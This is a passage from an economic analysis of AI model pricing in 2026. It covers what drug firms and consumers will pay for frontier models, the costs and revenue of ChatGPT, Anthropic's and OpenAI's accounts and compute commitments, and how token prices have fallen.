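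AI has not sped up drug discovery the way it has mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

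A drug company that can't test all the ideas it has gets little from paying for more of them, but it could have a very good reason to pay for better ones. In an invented example, testing a candidate drug in the laboratory costs $50,000. If 2% of a cheaper model's candidates pass, each success costs $2.5 million in tests. If 3% of a frontier model's candidates pass, each success costs about $1.67 million. The company could therefore pay up to $25,000 more for each of the frontier model's candidates without spending more per success. A model that suggested twice as many candidates at the same 2% success rate would save it almost nothing, because each success would still take $2.5 million in tests.

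Drug companies can also patent what they find, so they keep more of the value than buyers in mathematics or open-source security do. But they won't necessarily spend the money on a frontier language model. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised scientific models for tasks such as predicting protein structures, and scientists use these about as much as they use coding assistants. General models mostly help scientists with analysis, coding and writing, so a drug company might pay a large premium for a specialised model and use an ordinary language model for those other tasks.

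### Models that aren't for sale

Some of the most capable models have no list price because customers can't buy them. OpenAI describes the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and was not selling it when it announced the proof. If OpenAI had charged $200 per million output tokens, five times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the output for the Navier–Stokes problem alone would have cost $26 million, which few research groups could pay.

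A developer might restrict such a model to a small number of approved customers, for safety reasons or because it doesn't have enough chips. High prices only partly make up for having so few buyers. To earn $1 billion in annual revenue from 100 customers, a developer would need an average of $10 million a year from each, which a large bank or drug company could afford but most universities could not.

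The developer could instead sell the results without giving customers direct access to the model. OpenAI wants to become a major seller of cybersecurity and has begun talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and repairs flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. If a company paid $300,000 for an audit that took 10,000 agent runs, the tokens would account for only $51,000 of the fee at Astra's prices. The developer could pay staff to check the findings and still earn more than it would by selling the tokens.

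Customers may hesitate to share valuable secrets with a seller that also competes with them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on them. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. But it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. A mathematician might lose credit for a proof this way, and a drug company could lose a patent, so before paying frontier prices the company would want a firm promise that the developer won't train on its data.

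## Consumer assistants

Consumer chatbots have far more users than any other AI product, and most of those users pay nothing. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a looser measure because it counts people who open the app only once a month. An extra $2 a month from each ChatGPT user would bring OpenAI about $29 billion a year, more than Menlo's estimate for Claude Code and Codex together.

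ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That total includes business plans, and OpenAI has not said how many subscribers are individuals. In February, OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users, so the combined total has grown by about 70% since then.

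### What people ask for

OpenAI publishes monthly statistics on how people use ChatGPT, based on a sample of 1 million messages a month that a language model sorts by topic. Rijo (2026) reviews the results up to September 2026 in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Kind of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
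| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total. The sample leaves out business plans and Codex, so part of the decline probably comes from programmers moving to Codex.

Most of these requests don't need an expensive model. A cheap model can suggest a recipe or tidy up an email about as well as a frontier model can, so the gap in the buyer's rule is close to zero. Better answers matter more for questions about health or a child's schoolwork, where a mistake can do harm, but the people asking often can't tell which model gave the better answer.

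### What a user costs to serve

ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. It had about 700 million weekly users then, or 109 messages per user per month. The table assumes that each message uses 3,500 tokens, the average for a human request on OpenRouter, and that a tenth of those tokens are output. It uses list prices and does not account for caching.

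| Model | Cost per message | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 cents | $0.64 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1 cent | $12.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.9 cents | $51 |

Using Astra to answer every message from 1.2 billion people would cost $61 billion a year at list prices, well above OpenAI's total revenue. Even at half the list price, it would take most of that revenue.

A more realistic user might send nine messages in ten to Luna and one to a model as expensive as Sol. That costs $1.85 a year, more than two thirds of which is for messages to the expensive model. Sacra reports that users generate 1.5 billion images a week, or 65 per user per year. If each image cost one cent, they would add 65 cents, bringing the total to $2.50 a year. The total could easily be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they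 have had it.

OpenAI's costs per user give a rough ceiling on the cost of serving someone who only chats. Sacra reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for 2026, or just under $12 per weekly user. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports an audited cost of revenue of $7.5 billion for 2025, or about $11 per user. Both figures also cover coding agents, business customers and developers who buy tokens directly, so the average person who only chats must cost a good deal less.

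### Subscriptions, advertising and commissions

In the United States, ChatGPT's individual plans cost $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus, and $100, $200 or $500 for the three versions of Pro. If 80 million of the 100 million subscribers are individuals paying an average of $10 to $20 a month, they would bring in $9.6 billion to $19.2 billion a year, or $8 to $16 for every weekly user, paying or not. The true figure can't be much above that range, because businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra.

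Advertising revenue is growing fast from a low base. OpenAI shows ads to free users and Go subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE, and chooses the ads partly by the subject of the conversation. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. By August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Shops advertise heavily at that time of year, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

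Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year works out to $1.67 per weekly user, or about 0.13 cents per message. That is more than twice the cost of an answer from Luna, but only about an eighth of the cost of an answer from Sol. A better model would help an advertising business only if it brought people back more often or led them to click on more ads.

OpenAI expects much more. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reports a target of $2.5 billion for 2026, rising to $100 billion in 2030, when OpenAI hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be $36 per user, about 22 times the rate before the holidays. OpenAI already looks likely to miss the first target. If ads had earned an annual rate of $1 billion from January through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion in December, the total for 2026 would be only $1.4 billion. The 2030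 target is even harder to believe, because the advertising company WPP Media expects all generative AI advertising worldwide to reach $100 billion by then, according to Axios (2026), and Google will want a large part of it. Ad revenue still has room to grow, though, because fewer than 20% of free and Go users saw an ad on any given day in March, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*.

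A chatbot company could also take a commission when someone buys a product through its assistant. In November, OpenAI began a limited release of ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay by card after the user approves each purchase. Sacra notes that users buy directly from the shop, so a commission would require the shop's agreement. If one weekly user in ten spent $500 a year this way and OpenAI kept 2%, it would earn $10 a year from each shopper, or $1 per weekly user. At that rate, matching even the lower estimate for subscriptions would take $480 billion of purchases a year.

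| Source of revenue | Assumptions | Revenue per weekly user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 80 million individuals paying $10–20 a month | $8–16 |
| Advertising | The rate before the 2026 holidays | $1.67 |
| Commissions | One user in ten spends $500; the seller keeps 2% | $1 |

Free users cost about $2.50 each at list prices, so advertising doesn't quite cover them. But list prices include the seller's profit. At the 40–50% gross margins Evans cites, the text would cost about $1 and the total would be roughly $1.65, which advertising would just cover. Advertising can therefore cover the cost of a free chatbot that runs on small models, but it leaves almost nothing for training the next frontier model.

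### Light users, heavy users and limits

A flat subscription charges everyone the same, so light users pay for heavy ones. A Plus subscriber who sends 109 messages a month costs about $4 a month to serve, even if Astra answers every one, which leaves $16 of the $20 fee. But four runs of the 100-step agent described earlier would use up the whole fee at Astra's list prices.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured how much usage subscriptions allow by running coding and agent tasks on several plans until it reached their weekly limits. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports that the $200 plan allowed up to $14,000 worth of tokens a month at OpenAI's prices for developers, and that OpenAI would lose money on customers who used more than 5.7% of their allowance. Anthropic's $200 plan allowed about $8,000 worth, and its break-even point was roughly 10%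 of the allowance.

TechSpot's headline overstates the cost, because $14,000 is what a developer would pay for the tokens. In both cases the break-even point is about $800 of tokens at list price, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that serving them costs a quarter of that price. On that assumption, a customer who used the whole ChatGPT allowance would cost OpenAI about $3,500. If serving costs 50% to 60% of the list price instead, as Evans's margins imply, OpenAI would start losing money once a customer had used between 2.4% and 2.9% of the allowance.

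Suppose 100 people pay $200 each. Serving the 95 light users costs $20 each, and serving the five heavy users costs $3,500 each. The seller takes in $20,000 and spends $19,400, for a $600 profit. If one light user becomes a heavy user, that profit becomes a $2,880 loss. Raising the price for everyone may not help, because the light users have the most reason to leave.

Sellers usually respond by limiting expensive use. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, each Pro plan has an allowance for agent work, and the fastest mode uses it up at eight times the standard rate. Customers who run out can buy credits for some features, so the heaviest users pay by use, as businesses do. In *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, Albergotti (2026) interpreted September's new price tiers as a sign that computing capacity was scarce. Limits can also drive customers away, and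 OpenAI later cancelled a planned cut to the allowance on its $200 plan.

Sellers serve free users mainly with a cheap default model. In August, OpenAI removed the cap on free text messages and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default, with a "Think" button for harder questions, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026). Serving someone who sends 1,000 messages a month would have cost $5.25 at GPT-5.6 Luna's launch price and would cost 49 cents on GPT-6 Luna. Sellers can also use a router, as some software teams do, to send a birthday message request to a small model and a tax question to a larger one. But a user who gets a weak answer to a hard question may not realise that a better model was available.

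### Why a large surplus doesn't mean higher prices

Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got about $97 billion of this surplus from generative AI in a year. They asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up these tools for a month. The average among users was $98, nearly five times the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus.

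But OpenAI couldn't charge $98, because the question was about losing every chatbot, and someone who cancels ChatGPT can still use Gemini for free. A person who values ChatGPT at $98 a month and a free competitor at $95 would pay at most $3 for ChatGPT. Many people already have a second app installed. PYMNTS cites data showing that Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT the following month, so most of them evidently kept using both.

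An average also hides how much users differ. Suppose one user in ten values a chatbot at $530 a month and the other nine value it at $50. The average is $98, but a seller charging that much would earn $98 from one customer, while charging $50 would bring in $500 from all ten. People also tend to want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

OpenAI's plans suggest that many subscribers won't pay even $20 a month. At the start of 2026, it forecast that Plus subscribers would fall by 80% to about 9 million during the year, while Go subscribers would rise to 112 million, according to The Information. Losing 36 million Plus subscribers would cost $720 million a month. The new Go subscribers, paying $5 to $8 a month each, would bring in roughly $545 million to $870 million, so subscription revenue could have risen or fallen. Ads are unlikely to make up the difference when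 a subscriber downgrades from Plus to Go. Each downgrade costs OpenAI $144 a year, four times what it hopes to earn from ads per user in 2030.

### A consumer agent worth hundreds of dollars

Consumers might pay much more for an assistant that did their errands. OpenAI's Dots are agents that run on a cloud computer, work across a user's apps and continue after the conversation ends. If such an agent saved someone ten hours a month, and they valued their time at $25 an hour, it would be worth $250 a month to them.

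Errands also use far more tokens than conversation. One 100-step job a day would cost $153 a month on Astra and about $38 on Sol, a difference of $3.83 per job. That premium is easy to justify when money is at stake. If booking the wrong flight costs $300, preventing one such mistake in every 78 jobs would cover the premium.

If just 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 12 million people, paid $200 a month, OpenAI would earn $28.8 billion a year, again more than Claude Code and Codex bring in. The Information reported that OpenAI expected Pro users to make up less than 1% of its 122 million consumer subscribers in 2026, so it would need roughly ten times as many, or more.

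OpenAI launched an earlier consumer agent, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025 to do tasks such as buying ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reports that it reached 4 million weekly paying users, or 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time, but fell below 1 million within a few months. A person with knowledge of the project said people didn't know what to do with it. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. Poor reliability may explain some of the decline, and agents have improved a great deal since then, but better models don't increase the number of errands people have to delegate.

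A user who has to review and approve every purchase saves only part of the time the errand would take, and some websites block agents. An hour saved at home also doesn't produce income the way an engineer's hour does, so many people who would enjoy having an assistant couldn't afford one at $200 a month.

OpenAI now offers Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, Faisal reports, so a customer can try an always-on agent for $20. That may get people into the habit of using an agent, which ChatGPT Agent never did. It also makes it harder to charge much more later, unless the limits on the $20 plan are tight enough to make people upgrade. Evans argues that if a consumer agent caught on with hundreds of millions of people, today's data centres couldn't support it at any price.

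## How the spread of adoption changes a seller's costs and revenue

When more people use a model, its seller earns more but also pays for more computing. The effect on profit depends on what the new customers pay, what they cost to serve and how much capacity the seller booked in advance. Anthropic's accounts are the best place to study this, because the company had to publish a prospectus before going public. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

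### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table compares its revenue with its spending on computing and infrastructure, using figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Amounts marked "about" are calculated from the others.

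| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter, 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| First quarter, 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 27 cents of extra computing between the end of 2025 and the second quarter, and with 80 cents between the second and third quarters.

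Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it expected, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The unexpected demand therefore contributed to the loss, because the company met it with more expensive short-term capacity.

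The prospectus doesn't give the premium Anthropic paid for short-term computing. If it was 50% over the price under a long contract, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion by booking in time and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. Its revenue per dollar of computing would have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. A premium of that size would explain the whole decline, although Anthropic may have bought some short-term capacity in the second quarter too.

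Anthropic also doesn't separate the computing that serves customers from the computing that trains new models, so Sacra warns that the ratio in the table isn't a gross margin. The ratio still allows a rough check on the 40–50% margins that Evans cites. At a 50% margin, serving customers would have cost Anthropic $8.5 billion in the third quarter. If all of that cost was computing, only $1.4 billion was left for training and research, which seems far too little for a company that releases new frontier models every few months. Either Anthropic's margin is higher than 50%, or a substantial part of its serving cost goes to something other than computing, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell its models.

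Those resales also make Anthropic's revenue look larger. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. A seller that counted only its own share would report $80 of revenue and the same profit.

### OpenAI's accounts and the break-even point

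OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so its revenue isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, and its figures come from reporters who saw documents or spoke to people familiar with them. The comparison below uses *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the size of Anthropic's adjusted profit comes from Deutscher. Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, and OpenAI may define its own differently.

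| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion in the quarter, but its adjusted loss rose by $0.8 billion. Its costs must therefore have grown by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on course to use another $40 billion of cash in 2027.

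In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mostly on inference, for a gross margin of 39%, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. Research and development cost another $8.6 billion, and the operating loss was $9.3 billion. Anthropic doesn't provide such a breakdown.

These figures are enough to work out how much OpenAI would have had to sell to break even. If *R* is revenue, *m* is the gross margin and *F* is fixed costs, then profit is *m* × *R* − *F*. Setting profit to zero gives

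*R* = *F* / *m*

OpenAI's gross profit was $2.2 billion and its operating loss was $9.3 billion, so its fixed costs were $11.5 billion. At a 39% gross margin, it would have needed revenue of $11.5 billion / 0.39 = $29.5 billion a quarter to break even, about five times its actual revenue. At a 60% margin, it would have needed $19.2 billion, a little over three times as much as it had.

More customers bring a company closer to break-even only if its fixed costs don't grow just as fast. By the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion. If its margin was still 39%, the adjusted loss implies fixed costs of $14.8 billion, even excluding stock-based pay. OpenAI would then need revenue of about $38 billion to break even, and that figure had risen by more than its actual revenue had.

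### Paying for capacity years in advance

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion at the start of November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. An amended filing eight days later put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI told shareholders that it had agreed to buy an estimated $665 billion of computing by 2030, 龙 reports. Its own forecast of the total bill has since grown, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

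To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of computing, Anthropic would need about $1.5 trillion of revenue over the life of its $895.4 billion in commitments. Half of that money is due before 2031, which implies about $770 billion of revenue in just over four years, or an average of $181 billion a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $80 billion at the end of October. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year.

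This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the ratio could move either way. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, partly in its own data centres (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Better chips and more efficient models would let each dollar of computing serve more tokens, but competition may force sellers to pass those savings on to customers. Price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some of the commitments are for equipment that Anthropic will own, and it will spread that cost over several years in its accounts.

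Anthropic could also break even at a lower ratio of revenue to computing costs if its other costs grew more slowly than its revenue. Those other costs, including the donation charges, took 45% of revenue in the third quarter, so it would have needed $1.82 of revenue per dollar of computing to break even. If they fell to 30%, it would need only $1.43, and the commitments would require about $1.3 trillion of revenue.

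The greater danger is that customers don't come and Anthropic still has to pay for what it has contracted to buy. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in the original filing, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. It has more freedom with its SpaceX contracts, which it can end with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The nearest payments look manageable, since about $70 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027 and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit even before it sold its shares.

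Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a company that books too little computing loses customers to its competitors, while one that books too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile, so it expects demand to be higher about nine times in ten. A company with that policy will often run short, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and pay extra for capacity at the last minute.

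### How few customers provide the revenue

Most companies that use AI spend very little on it, and the top 1% of Ramp's businesses supply 80% of what the whole group pays OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian gives these figures for October 2026:

| Ramp customers | AI spending per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Median among the top 1% of spenders | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Median business | $16.32 |

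A business in the middle of the top group spends 625 times as much per employee as the median business, so a seller would need 625 median businesses of the same size to replace the revenue from that one customer.

Anthropic's own accounts show that its revenue is also concentrated among its larger customers, though less heavily. More than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, or about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share seems to be shrinking, since it was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its nine-month revenue came from customers who were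 breaking its rules, so it could lose some sales by enforcing them.

Surveys of adoption give a very different picture because they count companies rather than tokens. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI. Official statistics show lower rates and wide gaps between industries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 13.5% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2024 and 20% did in 2025. In 2024, the share was 49% in information and communication and 31% in professional, scientific and technical services.

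The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Eurostat's definition includes older tools such as image recognition and Ramp's customers probably buy new software earlier than most businesses. A seller can't infer much about demand from either rate, because a builder who occasionally asks a chatbot to write a letter and a software company whose agents run all day each count as one adopter. Heavy use is most common in the industries with the highest adoption, since Ramp's top spenders are mostly in technology, finance and technical services. Kharazian finds that spending has been slow to spread beyond those industries.

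Simply signing up the remaining companies wouldn't bring in much money. If every business on Ramp that doesn't pay for AI started spending as much as the average paying customer outside the top 1%, the number of customers in that group would rise by about three quarters. The group now supplies only 20% of revenue, so total revenue would grow by about 15%. Anthropic's revenue grew by three times that percentage in a single quarter.

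### What changes as more customers arrive

Wider adoption raises a seller's profit only by what the new customers pay minus what they cost to serve. The usual argument for it is that more customers share the fixed cost of training. If training costs $10 billion, a seller with 10 million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, and one with 20 million has to recover $500. That lower average doesn't itself add to profit, because the total training cost is the same. If each new customer pays $5 more than they cost to serve, 10 million new customers contribute $50 million, or 0.5% of the training cost.

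A broader customer base also makes revenue safer. Ramp's top spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in related industries, so many of these companies would cut back at once if investors stopped funding startups. If the top group halved its spending, a seller that got 80% of its revenue from that group would lose 40% of its revenue, while a seller that got 40% from it would lose 20%.

Large customers can also leave for reasons of their own. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A seller with thousands of medium-sized customers would lose less revenue if any one of them did the same.

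Steadier revenue can also lower costs by letting a seller book more of its computing in advance. In a hypothetical example, a seller expects to need 100 units of capacity but can count on needing only 60. It books 60 units at $1 each and buys the other 40 later at $1.50 each, for a total of $120. If a broader customer base lets it count on needing 80, it pays $80 in advance and $30 later. The total falls to $110, about 8% less, for the same 100 units.

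### Idle chips at the weekend

Utilisation is the share of available computing capacity in use over a period. A seller pays for most of its chips whether or not they are working, so low utilisation raises the cost of every token. Kharazian and Stevens found that Sunday accounted for 6.3% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses used in a week in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 14.3% if use were spread evenly across the week.

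If Saturdays are as quiet as Sundays, each weekday accounts for about 17.5% of the week's tokens. A seller with just enough chips for a weekday would then use 82% of its capacity over the whole week, and its cost per token would be 22% higher than if use were even across the week. It could serve 22% more tokens without buying more chips, as long as the extra tokens all came at the weekend. Nights probably leave more capacity idle, but sellers can fill some of the gaps by training models or by running work that customers submit at half price because it can wait.

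New customers therefore cost much less to serve if they use the model when others don't. Consumers who chat in the evening and at weekends can use chips that office workers leave idle, which is an advantage for OpenAI. Another thousand American companies with ordinary office hours would add to the weekday peak, so the seller would have to buy more capacity.

Use has become less evenly spread across the week as it has grown. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Sunday's share was 9.8%, and on the same assumptions uneven use added only 13% to the cost of a token. Kharazian and Stevens take the decline in Sunday's share as a further sign that people still direct most AI work. One reader objected that customers send most of their requests on weekdays, so even an agent working entirely alone would be busiest then. The seller's costs are the same under either explanation, but if the reader is right,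 more independent agents won't necessarily even out use by adding work at weekends.

### How adoption can double while profit falls

New customers often pay less than existing ones. Kharazian expects buyers to prefer fast, cheap models for uses outside engineering, and companies still waiting in 2026 may well have less to gain from AI than those that bought it first. A seller can attract new customers with a cheaper product, but existing customers can buy it too.

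In another invented example, a seller has a million customers who pay $1,000 a year each and cost $500 each to serve. Its fixed costs are $400 million. It introduces a basic plan that sells for $150 a year and costs $100 to serve, and a million new customers sign up for it. In the first outcome, 20% of the existing customers switch to the basic plan. In the second, only 5% switch, and 10% of the new customers upgrade to the full plan.

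| | Before | Many existing customers downgrade | Few downgrade and some newcomers upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-plan customers | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Basic-plan customers | 0 | 1,200,000 | 950,000 |
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $980 million | $1,192.5 million |
| Cost of serving customers | $500 million | $520 million | $620 million |
| Fixed costs | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
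| Profit | $100 million | $60 million | $172.5 million |

Adoption doubles in both cases, but profit falls by 40% in one and rises by more than 70% in the other. Each newcomer on the basic plan adds $50 of profit, and each existing customer who downgrades takes away $450, so one downgrade cancels the profit from nine new customers. Profit therefore depends less on how many people sign up than on whether the full plan is clearly better for those who already pay for it. A model company has to keep its frontier model noticeably better than its cheaper one at the work its best customers do.

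Advance commitments can reduce profit even in the good outcome. If the seller had expected most newcomers to choose the full plan and had booked an extra $100 million of computing that it couldn't use or cancel, its profit would be $72.5 million, less than before its number of customers doubled.

### Better models or more users

You and Bye ask whether AI companies' revenue grows because the models improve, which they call progress, or because more people take up what already exists, which they call diffusion. They think both have mattered. If models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, but diffusion usually slows after a few years. They can't yet tell whether each big improvement starts a new wave of adoption or whether the whole market will fill up.

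They cite ChatGPT as an earlier example of a wave. Its predecessor, GPT-3, earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised revenue more than tenfold, to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. Coding agents may be following the same course.

If wider adoption alone could keep revenue growing, OpenAI could cut back on training and collect the profits. Halving its research and development spending in the first quarter would have lowered its break-even revenue from $29.5 billion to $18.5 billion at the same margin. But if customers leave whenever a competitor has a better model, a seller has to pay for more training every few months just to keep its existing customers.

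Events in the third quarter suggest that customers respond to model quality. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when its models compared badly with its competitors', while OpenAI's growth picked up after it released new models. But OpenAI also cut its prices sharply, and some observers think AI use dips in the summer, so model quality may not explain all of the change in growth.

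Anthropic's accounts show that its growth has come more from existing customers than from new ones. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending nine times as much. Its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all its customers, those from a year earlier supplied nearly three quarters of its revenue. They may have spent more because the models improved or because more of their employees started using them, so AI use can also spread within a company that adopted it long ago.

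In October, the share of Ramp's businesses that pay for AI rose by one percentage point. Median spending per employee rose by 93 cents, or 6%, from September. Among the top 1% of businesses, it rose by about $840, or 9%.

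## How far model prices have fallen and how buyers responded

A seller whose customers use ten times as many tokens still loses revenue if the price per token falls by more than 90%. Reports of how far model prices have fallen vary enormously, mostly because they measure different things:

- the price of a fixed level of capability, such as the cheapest model that matches OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023
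- the list price of the newest frontier model
- the effective price, averaged over all the tokens that buyers use

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fastest. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites lower estimates of a tenfold to thirteenfold fall per year, or about 100-fold to 170-fold over two years.

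Few buyers saved that much, because most moved to better models as they came out. Throughout 2025, the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

### List prices at the top

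In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026, sorted the models into three tiers by input price, and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each tier. Each tier's half-life is the time its curve takes to fall by half.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Variation in price that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
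| Mid | $0.50–$5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Flagship prices therefore had almost no trend. But Du's method makes this result likely, since a flagship model whose price drops below $5 becomes a mid-tier model and no longer pulls the flagship average down. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, isn't a flagship today by Du's definition because it costs $4. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship but measures the mid-tier's decline from its $30 price.

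Even so, sellers mostly held prices steady for their top models. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept their launch price until a successor replaced them, often at the same price. Anthropic, for example, charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has cut its prices and introduced a more expensive top model. The July prices below come from Tunguz (2026), and Luna's earlier price is calculated from the 80% cut OpenAI made on July 30.

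| OpenAI model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, autumn | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, autumn | $0.10 | $0.50 |

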